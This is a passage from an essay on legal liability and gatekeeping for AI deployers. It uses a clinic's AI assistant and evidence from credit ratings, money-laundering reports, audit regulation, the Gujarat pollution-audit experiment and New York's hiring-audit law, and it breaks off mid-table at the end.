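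Counting the patients' waits raises the cost of having the nurse stop one wrong reply to about 500 dollars, or about 5,000 if errors become ten times rarer. The clinic's accounts will show what it spent on checking, but not the patient who waited or the practice that never bought an assistant. Huang's dissertation chapter *Gatekeepers as Precaution Takers* treats such costs to others as a general feature of gatekeeping, which can impose them on counterparties, other gatekeepers and third parties.

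Making the developer liable does not necessarily spare the deployer's customers the cost either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to competing firms. When the provider has to pay for accidents, it raises its access fees, and nobody's profits or investment in safety change. That result depends on the paper's simple cost assumptions, and De Chiara and colleagues reach a different result when buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. Still, the village practice could face a higher bill even if the law made only the developer liable.

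### Higher prices and honest customers

Hamdani argued in 2003 that when a gatekeeper's clients differ in their intentions, a price increase can drive away the honest ones rather than the dishonest ones. Suppose a company rents out an AI agent that makes phone calls. Ten of its 100 customers will each use the agent to commit 1,000 dollars of fraud. The company must pay for the fraud but cannot tell who will commit it.

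The expected bill is 10,000 dollars, so the company charges each of its 100 customers 100 dollars more. Forty harmless customers leave because of the increase. The fraud continues, so the remaining 60 must each pay 167 dollars extra to cover the bill. If another 30 harmless customers leave, the extra charge rises to 333 dollars. If the last 20 also leave, liability will have driven out all 90 harmless customers and left the ten fraudsters, who will stay as long as fraud earns them more than the 1,000 dollars extra that each must now pay.

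The price increases can stop early. If the 50 harmless customers who accepted the first increase all value the service at more than 167 dollars above its old price, the increase settles at 167 dollars and the damage is limited to the 40 who left. If each fraudster earns only 80 dollars from the fraud, all ten leave at the first increase and the company can withdraw the increase.

Hamdani notes that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, and this screening changes the result. If the company vets each customer for 20 dollars and identifies eight of the ten fraudsters, vetting costs 2,000 dollars and the two fraudsters it misses cause another 2,000 in losses. The remaining 92 customers share the total at about 43 dollars each. Fewer honest customers would leave at that price than at 100 dollars, unless the vetting itself turns many of them away.

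A general chatbot or an agent platform open to strangers is therefore more exposed to adverse selection than a hospital or an airline. The clinic's patients do not intend to cause harm. Some are riskier to answer, but the clinic can identify them from their records. An employer pays for its own screening tool, so it has no group of customers to spread the cost across.

### Blocking and warning too much

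Adverse selection works through prices, but a gatekeeper can also avoid liability by refusing more often. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) explains why, using Yale University as an example. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale because students used its network to swap music through Napster, and Yale immediately blocked the service. Students also used Napster for lawful purposes, but Yale lost nothing when those uses ended. A party that is liable for harmful uses but loses nothing by blocking lawful ones will block too much. The clinic is in a similar position if it earns nothing from a correct answer.

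Credit ratings provide the most detailed evidence. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and many observers blamed them for generous grades on the mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made agencies easier to sue. Investors previously had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the act, they need only show that it knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation.

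*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) compares corporate bond ratings before and after the act, using data from 2006 to 2012. After the act, the odds that a bond had a low, "speculative" grade were 1.19 times as high, other things being equal. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative grade for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. For example, that would raise a 30 percent chance of a false warning to 44 percent.

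Investors also reacted less to downgrades. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by 1.02 percent on average before the act and by 0.65 percent afterwards. The fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 percent. Bond prices reacted to upgrades as before. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this pattern to the one-sided penalty, since an agency risks a lawsuit if its rating is too generous but is rarely sued for one that is too harsh.

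The financial crisis makes it hard to compare these years, and a bond that survives for a year may still have been risky. But the study controlled for economic conditions and the issuers' finances. It also found larger effects in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch, and so had more reputation to protect. The odds of a false warning rose 8.21 times in those industries, and a recession would not obviously produce that pattern. A working paper, *The impact of the Dodd-Frank act on the informational content of credit ratings*, reached a compatible conclusion and found that companies became less likely to seek a rating from Fitch.

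Pressure on gatekeepers does not always have this effect. Dimitrov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cheng and Neamtiu, which found that ratings became more accurate and downgrades more timely after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dodd-Frank also had some mixed side effects. Basnet, Blomkvist and colleagues (2026) found that companies afterwards made fewer acquisitions but chose them more selectively, and investors responded more favourably to the announcements.

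#### Banks that report too much

Banks face fines if they fail to report suspected money laundering to the authorities. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows in a formal model that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes the reports less informative.

In an invented example, investigators have time to follow up 1,000 reports. A bank reports only its 1,000 most suspicious transactions. Of these, 60 involve laundering, and investigators find all 60. After fines rise, the bank files 10,000 reports, of which 90 involve laundering. If investigators cannot tell the strong reports from the weak ones, they will find about nine. The bank now reports 90 laundering cases instead of 60, so a regulator who looked only at that number would conclude that the fines worked.

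Evidence from Italy is more favourable to enforcement. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took some action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the theory of crying wolf would predict.

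The two findings are compatible, because inspectors can look at how a bank chooses what to report, while a fine for each missed case gives the bank a reason to report everything. That incentive is another reason for the clinic's tests to count the good replies the nurse blocks.

#### Copyright notices

Online hosts have a similar incentive. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields a host from liability for users' copyright infringement if it does not know of the infringement and quickly removes material once a rights holder complains. Spier and Van Loo (2025) report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99 percent of them automatically. They also note that many commentators think hosts remove lawful material to keep their protection.

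The number of actions does not show how many were mistakes. A 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield came closer by examining a random sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 28 percent raised questions about their validity, for example by ignoring a possible fair-use defence, and about 4 percent named material that did not match the copyrighted work at all. These figures describe the requests, not the hosts' responses. A host that complies with every request will also remove the mismatched material, and the act protects it from its users' claims if it removes their material in good faith.

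### Whether liability has driven AI services away

Credit ratings also provide a clear case of a service that disappeared because of liability. When section 11 liability was extended to the rating agencies, they immediately refused to let issuers cite their ratings, which was exactly the use that the new liability covered. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the rule for those securities.

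Nothing as clear has happened with AI deployers. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Parents had sued the company, in some cases over a child's suicide. But regulators were also asking questions, two senators had just proposed a ban on AI companions for minors, and the company's announcement cited regulators and news reports. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the events were too close together to separate their effect from that of the other pressures. The restriction applied to the group that the lawsuits described as harmed, so it was not obviously too cautious. Whether it was depends on how many teenagers had used the service without harm and lost something they valued.

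The other evidence is mostly predictions. Google gave the Munich court no proof for its warning about AI in search, and Colorado replaced its 2024 act before businesses' warnings about its cost could be tested. A drafter who hears that a rule will drive a service away can check whether the company has withdrawn the service only where the rule applies, and whether competitors under the same rule still offer it. If Google removed its AI overviews in Germany but kept them in Austria, the Munich ruling would be a plausible cause, whereas another explanation would be more likely if it removed them everywhere.

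Lawsuits are increasing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 978 percent rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The baseline was tiny, since generative AI was barely in use in 2021, and the figure comes from Testudo Global, which sells insurance against AI losses. Prominent cases among them, such as writers' copyright suits against OpenAI, target developers rather than organisations like the clinic.

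### Insurance

A business that faces a new liability usually insures against it, so the cost of a duty depends on whether insurers will sell cover and at what price. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

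CSIS applies nine standard criteria for insurable risks and finds that generative AI fails three. The largest possible loss is too great, nobody has good data on how often losses occur, and insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether those customers have safeguards. CSIS adds that many customers may rely on the same model, so a single fault could cause thousands of claims at once. Specialist policies exist, but their limits are only $25 to $50 million per customer.

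These filings show that insurers are worried, but not that deployers have stopped using AI, and CSIS says that most existing business policies still cover it. An insurer with an approved exclusion can choose whether to add it at the next renewal. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that the concern will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which began with tiny amounts and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

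CSIS draws the opposite conclusion from the same precedent. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify what their customers did about security. The disagreement is therefore mainly about speed. A legislature can affect that by requiring deployers to log their tests and their reviewers' detection rates, which would produce the information insurers lack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that insurers' refusals may slow adoption for now but push the industry towards clearer safety standards.

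If insurance exclusions become normal, they will weaken liability as well as make it more expensive. A small clinic without insurance could not pay a serious claim, so making it strictly liable would accomplish little unless the law also required it to carry insurance and an insurer was willing to sell it.

#### Paying twice for the same injury

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection to strict liability, which many scholars favour because AI is opaque and victims will seldom be able to prove negligence. Geistfeld argues that many victims already have their own cover, such as health insurance, so if businesses must also insure them, customers pay for two policies covering the same injury.

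Suppose a clinic's AI causes injuries that cost an average of 100 dollars per patient each year. Patients pay 80 dollars in health insurance premiums to cover 80 dollars of this and bear the other 20, for a total of 100. If the law makes the clinic strictly liable for the full 100, its insurer adds 30 percent for running costs and lawyers, so the clinic's fees rise by 130 dollars and patients pay 210 in all, including premiums. An injured patient may collect twice for insured losses, but few people would choose to buy that second payment. If patients place no value on it, strict liability leaves them better off only if it prevents more than about 52 percent of the injuries.

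The result changes a great deal if the health insurer can reclaim what it paid from the clinic's insurer and lowers its premiums to match. Patients then pay only the 130 dollars, and strict liability has to prevent about 23 percent of injuries. A drafter could therefore reduce the duplication by strengthening health insurers' right to reclaim, or by deducting their payments from damages. Deducting them would also reduce what the clinic owes, which would weaken its incentive to be careful.

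Geistfeld's argument is strong for physical injuries in countries where most people have health insurance, but weak for a rejected job applicant or a publisher that an AI summary accuses of fraud, because they seldom have insurance against the loss. Logue draws the opposite conclusion because health insurance gives patients little reason to be careful. They disagree about whether the injuries that strict liability prevents are worth more than the cost of the extra insurance, and neither can settle this without data on how much injury it prevents.

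### Limits and the deterrence they give up

Evidence on how many accidents product liability prevents is limited. Spier and Van Loo summarise a study by George Priest that covered many industries and found no connection between the growth of product lawsuits and accident rates. Smaller studies of light aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines found none either. These studies cannot rule out an effect, because safety regulation and other things that affect accidents were changing at the same time. But given their results, a drafter who limits liability may be giving up less deterrence than the arithmetic implies.

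#### Caps and reduced penalties

A cap limits what a deployer pays for one injury, and Coffee's and Partnoy's proposals for auditors are variants of it. A deployer that always pays up to the cap will make a check that reliably prevents the harm only if the cap is at least

cost of the check ÷ chance of the harm

| Error | Chance per output | Harm, dollars | Cost of the check, dollars | Smallest cap that keeps the check worthwhile, dollars |
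|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on a common drug | 5 percent | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Missed tumour | 1 percent | 50,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Fatal dose from a rare fault | 0.01 percent | 2,000,000 | 150 | 1,500,000 |

On average, each of the three checks costs less than the harm it prevents. A liability cap of 20,000 dollars would preserve the first two but eliminate the check against the fatal dose, so caps weaken deterrence most where harm is rare and severe. Under a cap of 2,000 dollars, the clinic would still check its drug advice, but a patient who lost 10,000 dollars would not be compensated for 8,000 of it.

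The calculation assumes that every injured patient claims. If only one in ten does, the cap for drug advice would have to be 20,000 dollars, twice the harm. Finding more errors would help more than raising the damages. Huang's chapter supports this for gatekeepers who must stop wrongdoing. They invest less if the state punishes wrongdoers more harshly but detects fewer of them, because fewer of their own failures come to light.

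For catastrophic losses, CSIS proposes a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law that combines private insurance for nuclear operators with a shared fund and a limit on liability. This would protect victims better than a liability limit alone, but deployers would still need to pay enough of the loss themselves to have a reason to prevent it.

Hamdani's 2002 article considers reducing penalties to limit over-blocking. Suppose a clinic earns 5 dollars from a reply that is worth 50 dollars to a patient and has a 2 percent chance of causing 1,000 dollars of harm. The expected harm is 20 dollars, so the clinic should send the reply, but it will refuse if it is liable for all of the harm. If the law reduces its liability to 10 percent, the same share as it gets of the reply's value, it expects to pay 2 dollars and sends the reply. It would still block a reply with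 an expected harm of 60 dollars, because it would expect to pay 6 dollars and earn only 5.

Reducing liability works only for a gatekeeper that loses something with each output it blocks, such as Hamdani's example of an auction site that earns a commission on sales. Yale earned nothing from its students' music, so any penalty would have led it to block. Reducing liability also discourages checks, because a clinic with a tenth of the liability skips its 100-dollar check. A negligence rule avoids that conflict only if the court or regulator requires the right amount of checking.

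#### Thresholds

Exempting small deployers would keep the village practice in the market, but its patients would lose protection, and a wrong answer about ibuprofen is as dangerous there as at a large hospital. The practice left because of the fixed cost of testing rather than the damages, so a statute could let small deployers rely on shared tests by a vendor or health authority while keeping them liable for carelessness in their own reviews. Any size threshold also gives a growing business a reason to stay just below it.

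Risk-based thresholds put the cost where the harm is greatest, but legislators have to list the risky uses in advance and may omit some, as the EU's list probably omits the clinic's message assistant. American bank regulators are trying a threshold based on the seriousness of the failure. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Reserve joined the other agencies in proposing to enforce the anti-laundering rules mainly against "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Under a similar rule for deployers, the clinic would be fined for a detection rate of 10 percent but not for a nurse's single mistake. A patient harmed by that mistake would have to rely on malpractice law.

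In their analysis of online platforms, Spier and Van Loo find the case for liability strongest when the victim is a bystander, like the Munich publisher, because a business gains no customers by protecting people who never use its service. Businesses have more reason to protect their own users, but only if those users understand the risk, and the clinic's patients cannot see how often its assistant is wrong. A drafter who wants to limit costs could therefore start with liability for harm to bystanders and to users who cannot judge the danger, and leave out professional customers who test what they buy.

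#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a deployer from liability if it meets stated conditions. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls this the carrot, because companies would receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbour for developers that join a private certification scheme. It would cover only lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing a model. Developers would still have statutory duties, such as those under civil rights and consumer protection law.

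The deployer gains certainty, but patients lose any precaution that the conditions omit. The same framework offers a weaker alternative, a presumption that a certified company was careful, which the injured person can rebut. A patient could then still win by proving that a certified hospital ignored bad results in its own tests. The hospital would keep some reason to do more than the conditions require, but there would be more lawsuits.

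Copyright law's safe harbour protects hosts that remove infringing material after a complaint, and American courts treat a host that deliberately avoids learning of an infringement as if it knew. A similar rule could work for an AI overview that repeats the same false claim about a company, because the company can see the text and complain. It would not help a patient who follows AI advice to take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, because she would complain only after she had started bleeding.

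#### Penalties for wrongful blocking

A legislature can also attack defensive gatekeeping directly, by making wrongful refusals expensive. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report a bank files. For the clinic, a regulator could use the results of planted-error tests and charge for both kinds of mistake, say 500 dollars for a wrong reply that the nurse passes and 20 for a good one that she blocks. Blocking would then pay only if she thought the chance that a reply was wrong exceeded

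20 ÷ (20 + 500)

or about 4 percent. Without the second charge, she would have a reason to block at the slightest doubt. Raising it to 100 dollars would move the threshold to 17 percent, and more dangerous replies would get through. The two charges should therefore reflect the actual harm of each mistake.

A clinic that stops answering messages altogether would avoid such a charge, because it could not wrongly refuse anyone. If the charge is too high, it may encourage clinics to do this. To keep the service available, a legislature would have to subsidize the checking or require clinics to offer the service.

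## Preventing capture and compliance on paper

Charging a clinic for wrong replies and for needlessly blocked ones works only if someone honestly reports how often each happens. The clinic would usually run the test itself or hire the tester, and good results save it money. It could also comply only on paper, by having a nurse click "reviewed" on every draft but read few of them. Company auditors have long had a similar conflict of interest, and lawmakers have tried several remedies.

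### How an auditor comes to serve its client

Companies pay the auditors who check them. In theory, an auditor stays honest to protect its reputation with its other clients. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) collects scholars' explanations for why this failed around 2000: partners had different incentives from their firms, audit firms were selling more and more consulting, and a few firms dominated the market.

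Suppose an audit firm has 500 partners, and one client pays it 4 million dollars a year. Signing this client's doubtful accounts carries a 5 percent chance of a scandal that would cost the firm 100 million. The firm's expected loss is 5 million dollars if it signs and 4 million if it refuses and loses the client, so it should refuse. But the partner in charge earns 600,000 dollars a year from this client, and that partner's share of the scandal's cost would be 200,000 dollars. Even if the scandal also ended a career worth 5 million, the partner's expected loss from signing would be 5 percent of 5.2 million, or 260,000 dollars, which is less than a year's earnings from the client, so the partner signs.

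Consulting adds to the pressure because hardly anyone notices when a company cancels a consulting contract with its auditor, whereas investors ask questions if it dismisses the auditor. Market concentration also makes reputation a weaker check on audit firms, because clients have few other firms to go to after a scandal.

An adviser can also want to look strict to the public and accommodating to the managers who hire it. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Eckstein and Shapira, 2024) describes this in the law and accounting firms that design companies' compliance programmes and investigate their failures. The managers want their adviser to have both reputations, because prosecutors and investors give a company credit for hiring a respected adviser. When something goes wrong, the managers can say that they relied on the adviser, and the adviser can say that it relied on what the managers told it. A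 hospital and the consultant who approved its AI software could make the same excuses.

### Andersen, Enron and the inspectors

Arthur Andersen earned about 52 million dollars from Enron, an energy trading company, in 2000, about 25 million for the audit and 27 million for other work. This was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so in theory it should have given up Enron before risking the rest. But Enron was by far the most important client of the partner in charge, David Duncan. When senior partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron, they noted that its fees might reach 100 million dollars a year, and they kept it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its account.

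In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years' profits by nearly 600 million dollars, and it went bankrupt in December. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded audit documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

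Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made the partners in charge of an audit hand it over after five years. It required a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, to choose and supervise the auditor. It also created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients and at least every three years otherwise. Langenbucher points out that the act did not fundamentally change auditors' liability. The company under audit also still pays the auditor's fee.

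The inspectors pick a sample of audits and read the files. Their most serious finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figures below are the percentages of inspected audits with such a deficiency. They come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, and for 2023 from Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, and a PCAOB release.

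| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46 | 38 | 23 |
| Big Four in the US | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 clients | | 52 | 18 |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | | 53 | 32 |
| Foreign members of the global networks | | 24 | 26 |
| Other foreign firms | | 76 | 58 |

More than two decades after the act, inspectors still found too little evidence behind nearly one in four of the audits they examined. The PCAOB's (2026) report on KPMG, which found deficiencies in eight of 64 audits, states that such findings do not mean the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, adds that inspection findings show how well firms comply with professional standards and are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The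 rate measures whether auditors did the work behind their signatures, much as a log of review times would for the clinic's nurse.

The drop in the Big Four's audit deficiency rates in 2025 may not reflect better audits. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, calculates that an improvement like the Big Four's would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have put their rate at 14 to 17 percent, but it was 8. Ernst & Young's rate went from 37 percent to 28 and then to 5. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, so the public cannot know whether the board removed any.

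Kramer admits that this is speculation. Small American firms have little political influence but improved as well, so favours to the Big Four cannot be the whole explanation. A generally more lenient regulator could be. Enforcement did slow. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, the board completed 28 cases against auditors in 2025 before its chair left in July and five afterwards. Drafters who set up a regulator to watch deployers should expect it to come under pressure too.

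### Capture without a client

The clinic with the message assistant has no outside client to please, but it can save money by rushing reviews. Suppose a nurse costs 60 dollars an hour and spends five minutes on each of the year's 10,000 drafts, for a total of 50,000 dollars. If a manager raises her target from 12 drafts an hour to 30, she has two minutes for each, and the clinic saves 30,000 dollars. If her detection rate then drops from 60 to 30 percent, she stops 60 of the 200 wrong replies instead of 120. At an average harm of 1,000 dollars, the 60 additional errors cost patients 60,000 dollars. If one in ten of those patients claims compensation, the clinic pays 6,000 dollars and is still 24,000 dollars better off. Its records still show 10,000 drafts and 10,000 reviews.

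Something like this has happened with simpler software. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after a program flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to review such refusals, and on paper a doctor had reviewed these. Cigna replied that the program was not AI and that it sped up payment for routine tests.

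Reviewers also face pressure to approve outputs when the AI system sells something. If an online pharmacy's chatbot recommends vitamins, the marketing department may lose an order each time a reviewer blocks an exaggerated claim, and it probably has more influence with the owner than the reviewer does.

The deployer may also depend on a single supplier. The clinic's assistant works inside its patient-record software, and replacing it would mean new contracts, new training and months of disruption. If switching costs $200,000, the clinic has a strong reason to accept the supplier's explanation of any fault that would cost it less. A contract may also prevent the clinic from warning others, as the Dutch hospital's agreement with Epic kept it from publishing the model's instructions. An auditor who depends on one client is in a similar position, although the client pays the auditor, while the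 deployer pays the supplier.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the experiment, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator.

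They took 473 factories and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- The auditor got a fixed fee from a common pool instead of a fee from the factory.
- Independent technicians went back to a random fifth of the measurements and repeated them at the same spot, without warning the auditor.
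- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, the reports were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. An implausible number of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors picked a number that would pass.

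Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than from finding more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely emissions vary from one factory to another. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

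The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. It would be risky to expect the full effect from copying only the cheapest, such as random assignment. Pollution also fell partly because a regulator with the power to shut factories read the reports. With a weaker regulator, honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

The method transfers best to AI where repeating a test can show whether the first result was right. For example, one tester can run a hospital's X-ray software on scans with known diagnoses, and another can repeat the test. If a public body repeats a random fifth of all tests, a tester who invents ten results has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them repeated. If a full test costs $20,000, the repeats add an average of $4,000 per hospital.

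The bonus for accuracy also fits Cunningham's argument that the law relies too much on threats. Auditors have long resisted promising to look for fraud, because showing that they can find it makes them liable for missing it. Cunningham would pay gatekeepers for taking on such work. A pool could pay a tester extra for each serious fault found, but only if a repeat test confirms it, so that testers aren't rewarded for inventing faults.

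### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools but still lets the companies being audited pay their auditors. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have had it audited within the past year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's pass rate by the highest pass rate of any group. If a tool passes 20 percent of men and 15 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not require the employer to do anything about a low ratio.

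The auditor must not have worked on the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But Langenbucher notes that the auditor needs no licence or other credential, and the employer still picks and pays the auditor.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the tool's output decides alone, counts for more than any other criterion or overrules the human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV, and then it does not have to provide an audit or an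 explanation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish audits. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit, whereas skipping the audit carries a fine of 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation, and only if the city finds out. Colorado's new law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, which may leave employers similar room to decide that their tools aren't covered.

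The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 for the two years to June 2025 and published the results that December. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection agency checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's team found 17 at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the agency handled complaints badly.

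The comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), attributes much of this to a lack of disclosure. The agency had trouble recognising violations when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they could hardly complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency accepted most of the recommendations. Better inspections would help with employers that hide a covered tool, but only a change in the law or the rules would reach those that define their tool as outside the law.

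### Who should keep the certifiers honest

Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* is about certifiers like the New York auditors, not the employers and hospitals that use AI. It divides certifiers into three groups: established audit and law firms, specialist start-ups, and publicly accredited bodies, such as the "notified bodies" that can certify high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Langenbucher argues that certifiers should not face the strict liability that Partnoy wants for financial gatekeepers.

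The standards for certifying AI systems are unsettled. Financial auditors work with terms such as "materiality", which have had an agreed meaning for decades, but AI researchers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. A court might therefore judge a careful certifier by a benchmark that was not settled when the certifier did the work. Insurers cannot easily price that risk, and certifiers would protect themselves by demanding more precautions than the system needs.

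Reputation also restrains AI certifiers less than it restrains auditors. A start-up has little reputation to lose and may win customers faster by certifying leniently. Established firms have reputations to protect, but many also sell consulting to the companies whose AI they would certify. Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it both audited Enron and sold it consulting.

There is also an expectation gap between what a certificate covers and what people think it covers. A certifier may have tested a hiring tool only for differences in how it treats men and women, without seeing the training data or the model. An applicant who reads "certified" may assume that the whole tool works. Strict liability would then make the certifier pay for faults in parts of the tool it had no access to, even though it could not have prevented them cheaply.

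The PIP breast implant scandal shows that a certificate can provide little assurance. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled its implants with industrial silicone instead of medical silicone, although the German certification body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. A patient sued, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, and left liability to national law. German judges then cleared TÜV Rheinland because it could rely on the manufacturer's documents, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

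In place of strict liability, Langenbucher proposes rules that apply before anything goes wrong:

- Transparency in two layers. Certifiers publish their testing methods and standards, and each client gets a short certificate or score that does not reveal its trade secrets.
- Accreditation and independence, on the model of the notified bodies. These have to be independent of the companies they assess and of those companies' competitors, may not sell them consulting, and need competent staff and liability insurance.
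- A counterpart in the client company, similar to the audit committee, whose members understand both the technology and the law and can hear bad news without the managers in between.

Langenbucher concedes that published methods let rivals copy a certifier's work and could lock in standards too early. The Gujarat experiment suggests that letting companies choose and pay their auditors is a more serious problem. Auditors there reported false numbers for particulates under that arrangement, even though the limits were clear and everyone knew how to measure them. Companies also pay the notified bodies that certify them under the AI Act, and most companies that need a certificate can choose the body. Accreditation helps because a supervisor can withdraw it, but somebody has to repeat the tests to find out when it should be withdrawn.

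These rules would also do little for the clinic's patients, because under the AI Act most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems, and deployers never deal with a notified body.

#### The reply from those who want liability

Supporters of strict liability have answers to each objection, some of which Langenbucher reports. Strict liability applies however careful the certifier was, so unsettled standards of care matter less. Because the people who sue are outsiders, the certifier cannot negotiate away their claims in its contract with the client. The argument about start-ups can also support liability. A firm with no reputation to lose has even less reason to be strict if it cannot be sued, though liability deters it only if it has money or insurance.

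Eckstein and Shapira want compliance advisers to face a real threat of being sued, though not strict liability. Such lawsuits are rare because outsiders have to show bad faith at an early stage without access to internal documents, and the managers who have the documents do not want to sue. Eckstein and Shapira would give shareholders better access to those documents, and let regulators go easier on a company that relied on an outside expert only if the expert could be liable or at least had to be open about the work. They would also cap damages and let courts divide the blame, so that advisers do not become too cautious.

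The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Langenbucher's objections apply mainly to judgements, such as whether a tool is fair, and much less to the facts in a certificate. If a certifier writes that it tested 5,000 applications but it tested only 500, the statement is false under any definition of fairness. A statute could make certifiers strictly liable for false statements about what they tested and how, but liable for their conclusions only if they were negligent.

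### Safeguards and the signs that they are failing

The table lists safeguards that a drafter can write into a deployer's duty, and what an inspector would notice if one stopped working.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns testers at random and pays them from a levy on deployers | Testers who please a deployer to get hired again | Deployers pay the same testers for advice; results crowd just above the pass mark |
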